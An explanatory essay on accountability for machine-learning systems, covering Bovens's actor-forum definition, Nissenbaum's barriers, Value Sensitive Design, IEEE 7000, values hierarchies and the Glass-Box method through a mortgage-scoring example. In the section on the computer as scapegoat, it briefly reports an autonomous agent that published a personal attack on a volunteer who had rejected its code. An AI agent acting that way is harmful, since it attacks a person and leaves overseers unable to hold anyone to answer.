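# Design-time specification and run-time monitoring for accountability in learning-based systems

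## Accountability and the three steps of recording, observing and tracing

Accountability in computing concerns who must answer for what a computer system does, and to whom. Philosophers and engineers were already arguing about it in the 1980s. The question is harder to settle for a learning-based system, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data or feedback rather than from rules its makers wrote. One approach has three steps. Before anyone uses the system, its makers record what they intend it to do. Somebody then observes what it does in use. When the two differ, an investigator traces the difference to its causes and to the people who should answer for it.

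A bank that scores mortgage applicants with a model trained on its past loans might refuse a woman because her score falls below its cut-off. She would want to know which facts lowered her score, whether they are true, and who at the bank can reverse the decision. The bank has to find out whether hers was an isolated case or one of several hundred, and whether any fault lies in its loan records, a component bought from a vendor, or the cut-off a manager chose. A regulator would care less about her case than about the bank's policy, and would ask whom the bank had decided to refuse, whether its refusals have followed that decision, and which officer is responsible if they have not. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) also uses credit scoring to show how the question changes with the level at which someone asks it. A score may predict default accurately and still be part of a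 lending system that discriminates.

If a programmer had written the bank's rule, an investigator could find the line of code that caused the refusal and ask its author about it. A trained model has no such line, because training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the past loans, and whatever rule results is spread across those weights. An AI engineer quoted in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) said that in ordinary software one can point to "line 300 in a specific file", but in a probabilistic system it is difficult to point at anything or anyone. Kroll adds that people turn to machine learning precisely where they find the rule hard to state. The rule therefore does not get the scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they write themselves.

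Recording happens at design time, before the system goes into use, and produces a specification, the set of norms and requirements that state the intended behaviour. Turning a norm such as "lend fairly" into something a person could check takes further work. Observing happens at run time, while the system operates. The system's inputs, outputs and actions go into a growing record, the trace, which a program called a run-time monitor can compare with the specification. Inspection before release cannot replace observing. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF* that providers of language models keep changing weights and safety layers after release, so a regulator may have inspected a different system from the one now running. Tracing starts from a divergence, which is a mismatch between the specification and the trace.

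*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) arrives at nearly the same scheme from a practical case. A company's AI agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company then needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. It can judge compliance only if a policy was already in place.

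### An actor, a forum and an obligation

Most of this literature takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of the European Union's institutions. Bovens found that people used the word for almost anything good about government, and narrowed it to "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

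An exchange of this kind usually moves from informing to debating to judging. The bank's refusal letter only informs the applicant. If she cannot question the reasons, or if the bank cannot face consequences whatever she concludes, the bank has not given her an account. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability, though nobody has to impose any. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish but still obtain redress.

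Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read four parameters out of this relation, and anyone who sets up an accountability scheme has to fill them in:

- **Who is accountable?** The bank as a company, a named officer or the vendor. An actor may have to answer because of its position or its ability to explain, without having caused the harm.
- **For what?** One wrong refusal, or a pattern of refusals that falls on one group.
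- **To whom?** The applicant, and also people who act for her or oversee the bank, such as lawyers, regulators and reporters.
- **Under which circumstances?** What the actor owes this forum, and when. The norms of the particular relationship decide it.

Bovens's own list is slightly different. He asks who must give an account, to whom, about what, and why they feel compelled to give it, whether from hierarchy, contract or choice. He also warns of "many eyes", where a court, an auditor and a professional body apply different criteria to the same conduct and may reach different verdicts.

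Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI itself as the actor in the accountability relation and concludes that too many current systems are not accountable, because people cannot question them, discuss their answers with them or sanction them. Cooper and colleagues object to calling a model accountable at all, because moral obligations hold between people. Their usage is better for practical purposes, since retraining changes a model's behaviour without penalising the model, whereas a bank that has to pay for the retraining has a reason to be careful next time.

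### Accountability and its neighbours

Several other concepts travel with accountability, and writers often swap one for another. The mortgage case pulls them apart.

| Concept | Meaning | A version of the case that isolates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | Having brought the outcome about | An employer truthfully reports that the applicant changed jobs, and the report tips her score. The employer did nothing wrong and owes nobody an explanation. |
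| Blame | Having caused harm through faulty action | An engineer knowingly skips a data check and the applicant loses the house. No law covers the lapse, no record shows it and nobody asks. |
| Legal liability | A debt to the person harmed | A rule makes the bank pay for any mistaken refusal, whoever was at fault. The bank pays and explains nothing. |
| Transparency | Openness to outside view | The bank publishes the model. Nobody has the standing to question the bank about it. |
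| Auditability | Enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and check behaviour | The bank keeps complete, tamper-evident logs that no outsider may open. |
| Accountability | An obligation to answer to a forum | An officer defends a refusal before a regulator in a closed hearing. The refusal proves sound, so nobody is to blame and the bank owes nothing. |

The separation is not perfect, because blame includes causation by definition, at least in the analysis by the philosopher Joel Feinberg on which much of this work relies. Blame therefore requires causal responsibility but nothing else in the table.

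The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in June 1996, is a large-scale example of liability without accountability. In Kroll's account, a subroutine tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The backup and the active copy crashed on the same calculation, and the guidance software then steered on bad data. The European Space Agency was plainly liable for a direct loss of about $370 million, but the inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, test engineers and managers, and no individual or team had to answer for the failure.

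Kroll illustrates the limits of transparency with a computerised lottery. Anyone can read and understand the code that draws a winner, but this does not make the lottery auditable. The operator can still run the draw a million times in private and publish the result it likes best, and the published number would not reveal this because one random number looks as good as another.

Whether accountability requires auditability depends on how accountability is defined. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, because they take accountability to mean that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility. By Bovens's definition, the bank's officer is still accountable even if she appears before the regulator with no records. The regulator can penalise the bank for having nothing to show, but without auditability it cannot establish what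 happened. Engineers often use the word as Nian and colleagues do. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) defines accountability as a property of a system that helps people uncover the causes of events. Applied to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, this definition requires an explanation of the chain of events but implies neither liability nor punishment for Uber or the safety driver. It is clearer to keep "accountability" for the obligation that binds people and "auditability" for the property of the system and its records.

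### Four barriers, before and after machine learning

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were eroding accountability through four barriers. In 2022, Cooper, Nissenbaum and others revisited these barriers for machine learning and found that all four remained and some had grown.

**Many hands.** Nissenbaum observed that no single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds a long pipeline in which some people frame the task and choose the data, others pick the type of model, and developers train it many times and keep the version that scores best on a measure they also chose. Another group monitors it after release. Harm can begin at any of these points, even with the choice of a random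 seed. Many builders also start from a model that many people at another company helped produce. A vendor can say that it sold a bank a general-purpose component, and the bank can reply that the vendor never stated the component's limits.

Cooper and colleagues nonetheless call the tracing of such harms an addressable technical challenge. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) gives a reason for more worry, which is that training combines all the contributions into one artifact, so a flaw in any source reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Having a single artifact also helps with testing, because one test of the bank's model covers every branch, while a test of one loan officer does not. Courts and regulators can also avoid the problem, and Bovens notes that they often hold the organisation to account as a whole instead of trying to separate out individual responsibility.

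Programmers regard bugs as a natural hazard of any large program. Nissenbaum, whom Cooper and colleagues quote, complained that people then accept the damage for the sake of "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". A mistake that once seemed unavoidable starts to look negligent when a tool exists that would have caught it. Machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because some error is part of the method and a developer can honestly say so. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. It would give about 600 wrong results in 10,000 patients, and the developer could call every one of them expected. If accuracy in the clinic then dropped well below 94%, the developer could call the drop a bug, although careless work or a change in the patients may explain it.

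**The computer as scapegoat.** Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes the wound but has no intent. With trained models, engineers can support this excuse mathematically. Once they have shown that a detector errs 6% of the time, they can present each error as a property of the detector, though people decided to release it at that rate. Cooper and colleagues observe that this excuse and the previous one reinforce each other, because developers can answer criticism of the error rate by calling the individual case a bug, and criticism of the bug by pointing back to the error rate. Autonomous agents make the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues describe one, running on the open-source software OpenClaw, that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. For more than a week nobody could identify its operator, so the agent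 was the only known party.

**Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for harm. Cooper and colleagues see the same pattern in vendors that cite trade secrecy to refuse independent audits, and in manufacturers that blame the user, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. They favour strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm must pay for it, even without proof of fault. This would help the mortgage applicant and give the bank and its vendor a reason to take care, but it would not oblige either of them to explain the refusal.

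Nguyen and colleagues think that talk of barriers is too hopeful. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derive 20 conditions under which, they argue, no amount of effort can achieve accountability. This claim is weaker than it sounds because it holds only while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same, and they allow that changing the arrangement may restore accountability. Much of their list, such as unclear regulation or an officer with no real authority, is therefore made up of obstacles that somebody could remove with some difficulty. No reform can make an AI system able to bear punishment, but that matters only to people who want to punish the system itself. Their better point is that earlier authors studied the barriers one at a time, although barriers interact in practice. For example, a long supply chain also makes a model harder to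 understand and gives each firm in the chain someone else to blame.

### Why the expectation has to be on record

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, poorly articulated norms underlie many of these barriers. If nobody has specified what each party must do, nobody can tell which of the many parties involved failed to do it. Without a programming standard, nobody can distinguish an innocent bug from a negligent one. Cooper and colleagues argue that standards of care, the accepted rules of sound professional work, provide "a baseline against which one can evaluate deviations from expected behavior". A forum needs such a baseline to judge that conduct fell short.

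When critics said that Northpointe's risk-assessment tool was racially biased, the company replied that different mathematical measures of fairness are incompatible with one another, and pointed to a measure on which its tool showed no bias. If its customers had specified a fairness measure in advance, the company could not have chosen one after the accusation.

Learned behaviour makes the gap worse, because a wrong rule can look like a good one. Kroll describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients survived more often in the training data because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors caught the mistake because they knew from their medical training that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which gave them a baseline for judging the model. A mortgage applicant has no comparable knowledge of what her score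 should be, and neither does a regulator unless the bank wrote down what it expected.

One objection, which Kroll supplies, is that accountability does not strictly need a prior rule. Judges decide what was reasonable case by case, and a legislature may deliberately leave the rule vague for contested values such as fairness because its members could never agree on a precise one. That is right, but without a prior rule a forum must decide what the bank should have done while also finding out what it did, and the bank can fairly protest that nobody told it what was required. A written specification can leave the contested part open and still fix the rest, such as which data the model may use and who reviews a refusal.

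Recording an expectation also does not guarantee that it was a good one. Kroll distinguishes between whether a system follows its rules and whether those rules are the right ones. The Ariane 5 engineers, for example, reused Ariane 4 code in which a number conversion had been left unprotected to save computing effort, and they did not re-examine that choice for the new rocket.

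## Value Sensitive Design

Value Sensitive Design is a method for working out which values a technology should respect, and whose interests count, while its makers can still change it. The human-computer interaction researcher Batya Friedman began developing it in the mid-1990s. In 1999 she and the psychologist Peter Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab. Designers have since applied the method to web browsers, heart implants and a collection of interviews about the Rwanda genocide tribunal. Teams that follow the method have to give reasons for their choices, and most of its techniques produce a written record of those reasons.

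Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. They hold that people shape technologies, which in turn shape people's lives, so a team may redesign the rules around a system as well as the system itself. At one large software company, for example, researchers designed a shared store of code and advice together with its management policy. The software allowed anonymous posts, and the policy determined whether contributions would count in an employee's annual review.

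### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, the team reasons about whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake and what each value means in this setting. In an empirical investigation, the team studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In a technical investigation, the team studies the technology, either by examining how an existing design helps or hinders a value or by building a new design. Teams go back and forth among the three because an interview may reveal a group of people that the conceptual investigation missed.

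Research on web browsers by Friedman and others used all three. They began by analysing informed consent, which requires that a user receive and understand the relevant information, be competent to agree, agree voluntarily and have a way to express agreement. They judged the browsers of the late 1990s by these criteria and found fault with how they handled cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning visitor. They then built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that let people manage cookies at the moment a site tried to set them. In a related study, they asked people to draw a secure connection. Some drew encryption protecting information as it crossed the network, and others drew a box around a place on the web, so a notice that a connection was secure would have meant different things to the two groups.

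### Techniques and the records they leave

Friedman and colleagues describe fourteen techniques, most of which a team can use in any of the three investigations. Most projects start with a stakeholder analysis, which identifies direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. When researchers showed a live view of a public plaza to people in windowless offices, the office workers were the direct stakeholders and the people crossing the plaza were the indirect ones. The view may have benefited the office workers physiologically, but it may also have reduced the privacy and security of the people in the plaza, especially women.

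For the mortgage model, the loan officer who reads the score is a direct stakeholder. If the officer enters the applicant's details, the applicant is an indirect stakeholder. The children who would live in the house are also indirect stakeholders. One person can be both, like a planner who runs a simulation of a region's transport and also lives in the region.

The team writes down how each group might gain or lose. Because almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, the team then has to shorten the list. Friedman and colleagues suggest naming as many groups as possible, then giving priority to those strongly affected, particularly where a moral issue arises, and to large groups that are somewhat affected. The finished record defines each group, lists the expected benefits and harms, and explains why some groups were included and others left out. It can also guide later research.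 *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) analysed who uses AI design tools and who is affected by the results, then drew on that analysis for the list of values shown to pilot participants and the conflicts raised in interviews.

A value scenario is a short story about a technology after many people have used it for a long time. Researchers studying phone apps for parents wrote about twenty. In one, an imaginary app called PhoneTracker lets a parent secretly switch on a teenager's microphone and read his messages. Paul trusts his son Ben, but he installs the app after a colleague tells him that any parent without it is negligent. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns things about Ben's friend Jon that Jon's own parents probably do not know. When Ben discovers the app, he throws the phone away. Unlike a list of features, the story shows how the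 app affects an indirect stakeholder, Jon, and changes what other parents regard as responsible.

Stakeholders can write scenarios too. When other researchers asked homeless young people how a phone might keep them safe, one wrote that he would record police harassment, while another warned that calling the police could get him beaten for snitching. Each scenario serves as a record, so if a harm it describes later occurs, the makers cannot easily tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

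Value dams and flows is a technique for choosing among design options. The team asks stakeholders about each option and removes any option to which even a small share strongly object (a dam). Among the rest, it gives prominence to options that many people find appealing (a flow). Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at about 7 to 10%, and they call the right figure an open question. Suppose the bank surveys 200 people about three options:

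| Option | Strongly object | Find appealing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse low scorers with no human review | 46 (23%) | 60 (30%) | Removed |
| Use shopping records in the score | 18 (9%) | 90 (45%) | Removed at a 7% threshold, kept at 10% |
| List in the refusal letter the facts that lowered the score | 2 (1%) | 150 (75%) | Given prominence |

Whether the bank uses the shopping records depends entirely on a threshold for which nobody has a principled figure. The count can also miss a small group. If people paid in cash made up 4% of the sample and all of them objected to an option, they would still fall short of 7%. The bank could guard against this by counting each stakeholder group separately. Either way, the record should contain the counts, the threshold, the date the bank set it and the rejected options, because an investigator may want to know whether the bank considered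 a safer design and why it rejected that design.

For interviews, researchers also write a coding manual, which defines the categories they use to sort people's answers and gives sample answers for each. The manual for the plaza study was 36 pages long. An outsider can use it to check whether the researchers were right to class a remark as a concern about privacy.

### The thirteen values

Friedman, Kahn and Borning's founding chapter, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, lists thirteen values that often come up in the design of computer systems.

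| Value | Meaning, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | The right to possess, use and manage a thing or information, and to profit from it |
| Privacy | A person's say over what others learn about them |
| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use the technology successfully |
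| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will and suffer betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals |
| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by someone who understands what they agree to |
| Accountability | Actions can be traced to the one person or institution that performed them |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time |
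| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without harming future generations |

Accountability in this list is closer to auditability than to Bovens's obligation to answer to a forum. A team that relies on the list to cover accountability may therefore build good logs without setting up a forum to answer to.

### Applications to AI systems

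Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to algorithms in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*. They objected that developers of machine-learning systems usually pick a single quantity to predict, which leaves out much of what people care about, and train on past human decisions, which may repeat old mistakes. In their five-step version, a team studies the stakeholders, builds prototypes that reflect what it learned, agrees with the community on how to work together, deploys and revises the system, and evaluates its acceptance, accuracy and effects.

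The researchers tried this approach on WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia volunteers who look after a topic such as military history. The number of active projects had fallen from a peak of 2,157 to 506 by July 2017, and the researchers wanted to recommend new members to them. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, whereas Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep beginners. Organisers also wanted to send the invitations themselves, and one wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

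The researchers tabulated these positions as pluses and minuses for each group, then applied a version of dams and flows. Strong objections ruled out automatic invitations. Where preferences differed, the researchers built several alternatives, running four ranking algorithms side by side, two based on an editor's interests and two on the editor's ties to current members. They also ranked beginners separately from experienced editors so that beginners would not disappear from the list. After the first batch, organisers noticed that some recommended editors had records of vandalism, so the researchers added a filter.

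Over six months, 16 organisers received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited beginners and experienced editors at nearly the same rate, 32% and 34%. Organisers invited 47% of the editors recommended by the simplest algorithm, which counted an editor's recent edits on the project's topic, compared with 16 to 28% for the other algorithms. Most newcomers soon edit less. From one week to the next, edits within the project fell by 62% among experienced editors who received no invitation, but by 19% among those whom an organiser invited. Organisers' invitations had no detectable effect on beginners, and neither did standard invitations that the researchers sent to editors picked at random.

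The organisers chose whom to invite, so they may have picked people who would have stayed anyway, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The study also did not compare the recommender with one designed without the method, so it cannot show that consulting stakeholders produced a better tool. It does show that a team can turn a stated preference into a visible feature. For example, when organisers complained about vandals, the team added a filter. Such changes were comparatively easy because the recommender ranked people by rules that the researchers had chosen by hand. Zhu and colleagues list translating human advice into changes to a statistical model as an unsolved problem.

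*Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) took the same approach to a trained model, interviewing stakeholders in a machine-learning system that predicts quality on Wikipedia. Work of this kind is rare in healthcare AI. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites a review of the method's use there that screened 819 articles and found only nine with meaningful engagement.

A developer can write some values into a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that take precedence over what a user types. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts, sorted their contents into seven topics and asked 109 people to rate how important the thirteen values are for such prompts on a five-point scale. Privacy came first, with an average of 4.72, followed by freedom from bias and human welfare. Accountability was among the six values that averaged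 above 4. Environmental sustainability and identity came last, but both averaged above 3 ("moderately important").

These averages would not help a developer whose safety instructions conflict with users' autonomy, because people who rate everything as important have not said what they would give up. Neumann and colleagues learned more from a second exercise, in which participants picked up to five values for particular topics. The order changed, with freedom from bias overtaking privacy on average. Participants often chose calmness and courtesy for instructions about communication style, but seldom otherwise. A developer who ranked values once for a whole product would miss these differences.

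### A standard for the process: IEEE 7000

In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7000-2021, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. It resembles Value Sensitive Design, but it is a procedure that an organisation can claim to follow and an assessor can check. The lab's techniques are a toolkit that designers may adapt freely.

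Under the standard, an organisation describes how the system will operate and in what setting, then gathers values from stakeholders and ranks them. It derives "ethical value requirements" from the ranked values and treats failure to meet one as a risk the design must control. A separate process covers what the organisation tells stakeholders throughout. The project team keeps a value register that links each value to the resulting decisions and requirements. This is more useful to an investigator than a folder of interviews and stories, because she can trace a requirement back to the people who asked for it.

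Conformity to the standard is weak evidence about the product, because an organisation can complete every process, rank its values badly and still build a harmful system. The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing fair or privacy-preserving algorithms.

### Objections to the list, the ethics and the designer's role

In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued that starting with a ready-made list of values prejudges the inquiry. Researchers who start with thirteen categories will find those thirteen and may overlook what matters to the people they are studying. Le Dantec and colleagues wanted fieldwork to come earlier and used three case studies to show how it could bring out local values. Friedman and colleagues concede much of this. They call any such list incomplete at best and warn that designers can misuse it to favour the listed values over others of equal importance.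 They still defend it as a starting point, and as a way to give values legitimacy in organisations where nobody normally discusses them, provided that the team also asks stakeholders open questions.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the list misses. The researchers used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used or tried to use the AI agent OpenClaw. They kept all thirteen values except courtesy and added nine more after reading a sample of 50 posts. The nine additions accounted for 60% of the posts, including 19.8% for dependability and 14.0% for affordability. One user had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether the agent had anything scheduled.

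Part of that 60% comes from using the word "value" loosely. The original list was meant for values with ethical import, and wanting a cheap and reliable agent is an ordinary consumer preference. But the additions also include security and meaningful human control, which are not trivial. Relative to each topic's share of all posts, values came up most often in discussions of what the agent cost, what it could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask permission. A team working only from the thirteen values might write careful rules for the agent's answers and forget to set a spending limit. The survey of system prompts could not have revealed this omission, because participants chose from the standard list.

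Noëmi Manders-Huits raised the deeper objection in 2011 that value sensitive design has no ethical theory of its own, so it cannot distinguish what people want from what is right, or settle a conflict between values. A team that concludes an option is acceptable because most stakeholders accept it has derived a moral conclusion from a survey. For example, dams and flows would keep a design under which a lender refuses an unpopular minority if few of the people surveyed objected. Zhu and colleagues run a similar risk when they use "value" interchangeably with motivations, needs and interests.

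One reply is that the method was never meant to be a moral theory. Brey (2009) places it within computer science rather than ethics, which leaves a team free to use whatever ethical theory it finds convincing. IEEE 7000 follows this approach by having teams use several theories to identify values, including ones based on consequences, duties and virtues. This answers the complaint that the method ignores ethics, but it does not tell a team what to do when the theories disagree. The gap is tolerable for accountability as long as the team records the standard it applied. A regulator can reject a bank's stated reason for putting profit before equal treatment, but if the bank reports only that stakeholders were content, the regulator must first work out what the bank thought it was justifying.

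The remaining criticism is that designers choose the stakeholders, interpret what they say and write the report. Borning, one of the method's founders, made this point in a 2012 paper with Michael Muller. They asked researchers to give participants a stronger voice in publications and to be open about their own background and views. They also wanted the method's proponents to soften their claims about universal values.

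The later survey of methods adopts much of this. It recommends that designers state who they are and where they stand, and that they distinguish the values the project has publicly committed to from their personal values and from those of the stakeholders. On UrbanSim, a computer simulation for planning land use and transport, the designers favoured protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. They scheduled regular design reviews to check that their own preferences were not influencing the design.

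This kind of openness exposes the designers' power but does not reduce it. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue that the definition of a stakeholder gives designers too little guidance. They imagine a tool that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. Under that definition, the owner of a for-profit prison is a stakeholder because exaggerated predictions would send him more prisoners, but a legislator who neither uses the tool nor is affected by it is not, even though voters elected her to decide such matters. They would either limit the term to people to whom the system owes a moral or contractual obligation or give priority to marginalised groups.

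The prison owner example is weaker than it looks. Listing him as a stakeholder does not oblige anyone to follow his wishes, and it is useful to record that somebody profits when the tool errs in one direction. The proposed repair also leaves the hard part to judgement, since Ajmani and colleagues assume that the system owes the prison owner nothing. The legislator is the better example, and it matters for accountability. A financial regulator neither uses a bank's model nor is affected by it, so a team that applied the definition strictly would leave out the forum to which the bank must answer, and the regulator would have no say in which records the bank keeps.

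### What an investigator finds in the file

If the bank had followed the method, the regulator could later open the file and learn whether anyone had thought about applicants who are paid in cash, what harms the team foresaw, which options it rejected and how many objections led it to do so, and what it meant by freedom from bias. If the documents are dated before the launch, the bank cannot invent a more convenient aim after a complaint, as Northpointe was free to do with its measure of fairness. The regulator could also see who made each choice if the team recorded names, which the lab's techniques do not require.

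She could not give the file to a programmer and ask for a list of the refusals that violated its values. Even when carefully defined, "freedom from bias" does not specify which groups to compare, which error rate to measure or how large a gap is too large. A few decisions are definite enough to check, such as a rule that a person must review every refusal, but these concern the procedure around the model. For the model's own behaviour, someone still has to turn the value into a number, and later writers use a values hierarchy for this step. Training adds a difficulty that the method's founders did not face with browser cookies, because the bank's team could agree on every value in the file and still have no line of code in which to put them. Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel have proposed changes to the method because of this difficulty.

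## Turning values into requirements that can be checked

A values hierarchy is a diagram that connects a value to requirements a person can check. Values are at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed it in 2013 because a value such as privacy is too general to guide an engineer's choices directly.

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conceptualising a value from specifying it. Conceptualising a value means defining it, mostly without regard to a particular setting. Specifying it means translating that definition into norms and requirements for one setting. He uses a health app to show how much the requirements depend on the definition. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can and delete it after a while. If privacy means control over one's own information, the app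 may collect more, but it needs a screen where users choose who sees what and a database that records their choices. Privacy can also mean that information flows only where people find it appropriate, for instance to a doctor but not to an employer. The developers then have to establish beforehand which flows people find appropriate and design the app accordingly.

In slides for a talk also titled *Design for values*, van de Poel works through a whole hierarchy for biofuel. One branch runs from sustainability through justice among people alive today to the norm that biofuel should not raise food prices. The two requirements under that norm are that the crop must be inedible and that it must not compete with food for farmland.

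Reading the branch upwards explains what each item is for. The crop must be inedible to keep food prices stable, and prices must be stable for the sake of justice. Reading it downwards tests whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value. A requirement can have the right purpose and still not be enough. An inedible crop planted on former wheat fields still makes bread more expensive, so a company could truthfully say that it chose the crop to protect food prices without having protected them. The requirement about farmland is meant to prevent this.

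Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, write the downward link as "X counts as Y in context C", a formula from the philosopher John Searle and later work in logic. The formula includes context because the same handling of data may count as fair use in the United States but not in Europe. For the upward link, they follow van de Poel and write "X is done for the sake of Y". They use counts-as to link norms to values, but use only for-the-sake-of in the last step, from norm to requirement. The biofuel company went wrong at that step, so an assessor should ask the counts-as question there too.

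### The Glass-Box method

People outside a company often cannot inspect its model, and inspecting a trained model may not explain much anyway. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore put a "glass box" around the system, a set of visible limits on its inputs and outputs. If the inputs and outputs stay within these limits, the system counts as adhering to the value in that context. The same test can be used for a neural network and a set of hand-written rules, so the two can be compared.

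The method has an interpretation stage and an observation stage. During interpretation, stakeholders translate values into norms, and then into requirements that mention only inputs and outputs. During observation, an observer checks those requirements by formal verification, simulation or monitoring. The observer then traces the results back through the norms to report which values the system respected and under which interpretation.

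Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that decides on mortgages. They find at least three ways to interpret fairness in this system and add a norm for privacy, but stress that other people might choose better norms.

| Reading of the value | Norm | What an observer has to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair between bank and customer | Grant a loan below 70% of what the bank would get by seizing and selling the house | One application |
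| Fair between bank and customer | Grant a loan whose monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income | One application |
| Fair between customers | Give the same decision to people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000 | Many decisions from one period and region |
| Fair over time | Do not change policy drastically without warning | Decisions from before and after a change |
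| Respect for privacy | Use only information that the customer also gives the tax agency | The data that enter the system |

The 70% norm protects the bank, which could sell the house, deduct its costs and still recover its money. The 30% norm concerns what the customer can afford. Both norms forbid only certain refusals, so the bank may still lend to a very rich customer whose payments would take 40% of her income.

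Suppose a house would bring $200,000 in a forced sale, and an applicant who earns $2,500 a month asks to borrow $130,000 with monthly payments of $1,000. Her loan is 65% of the sale value, so the bank must lend under the 70% norm. Her payments would take 40% of her income, so she has no claim under the 30% norm. If satisfying either norm is enough, she gets the loan, and the bank is safe even if she later loses the house. If she has to satisfy both, the bank may refuse her. Aler Tubella and colleagues explain that the "ands" and "ors" between norms are part of the interpretation, but they do not choose between "and" and "or" here, so a bank would have to.

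The rule about similar applicants can conflict with a sharp cut-off. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose payments would exceed 30% of income, and two 36-year-olds both want a loan that costs $1,190 a month. One earns $4,000, would pay 29.75% and is accepted. The other earns $3,950, would pay 30.1% and is refused. Their incomes differ by only $50, so the rule requires the same decision for both. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the 30% norm to be fair between customers, but near the cut-off it treats people differently whom their own definition counts as similar. Any sharp cut-off will do this once there are enough applicants, because a chain of people each $100 apart links the poorest to the richest. The bank could tolerate a small share of similar pairs who get different decisions, or replace the yes-or-no decision with an interest rate that changes gradually with income.

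The definition of "similar" can also introduce bias. If the bank compares applicants' expected income over ten years instead of just the next year, it favours those with permanent jobs, since temporary workers cannot guarantee an income that far ahead.

Privacy conflicts with fairness when a couple applying for a loan are expecting a child and one of them plans to work part-time after the birth, cutting their income to 75% of its current level. If they earn $4,000 a month and the payments are $1,100, the loan takes 27.5% of their income now and nearly 37% later. The bank may think it unfair of them not to disclose the plan. The couple may answer that the plan is private and that much can happen before the birth. The tax-agency norm is a compromise, under which they must tell the bank whatever they tell the tax agency and nothing else. It would also presumably keep shopping records out of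 the score, regardless of how many customers objected to them in a survey. Customers who want more privacy could look for a bank that asks for less information and lends more cautiously.

The bank must also decide how tight to make the box. A ceiling on interest of 1.5 times the central bank's rate allows 6% when that rate is 4%, but it is too tight when the rate falls to zero, because the bank then has to lend without interest. A ceiling of the central bank's rate plus two points still allows 2% when the rate is zero, but Aler Tubella and colleagues suspect that it is too loose to guarantee much fairness. They do not explain why. One likely reason is that a ceiling does not restrict differences in the rates below it, so with a central bank rate of 4% the bank could charge one customer 4.5% and an identical customer 6%. The first ceiling has the same weakness, so a box can be too tight about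 the level of interest and still too loose about equal treatment.

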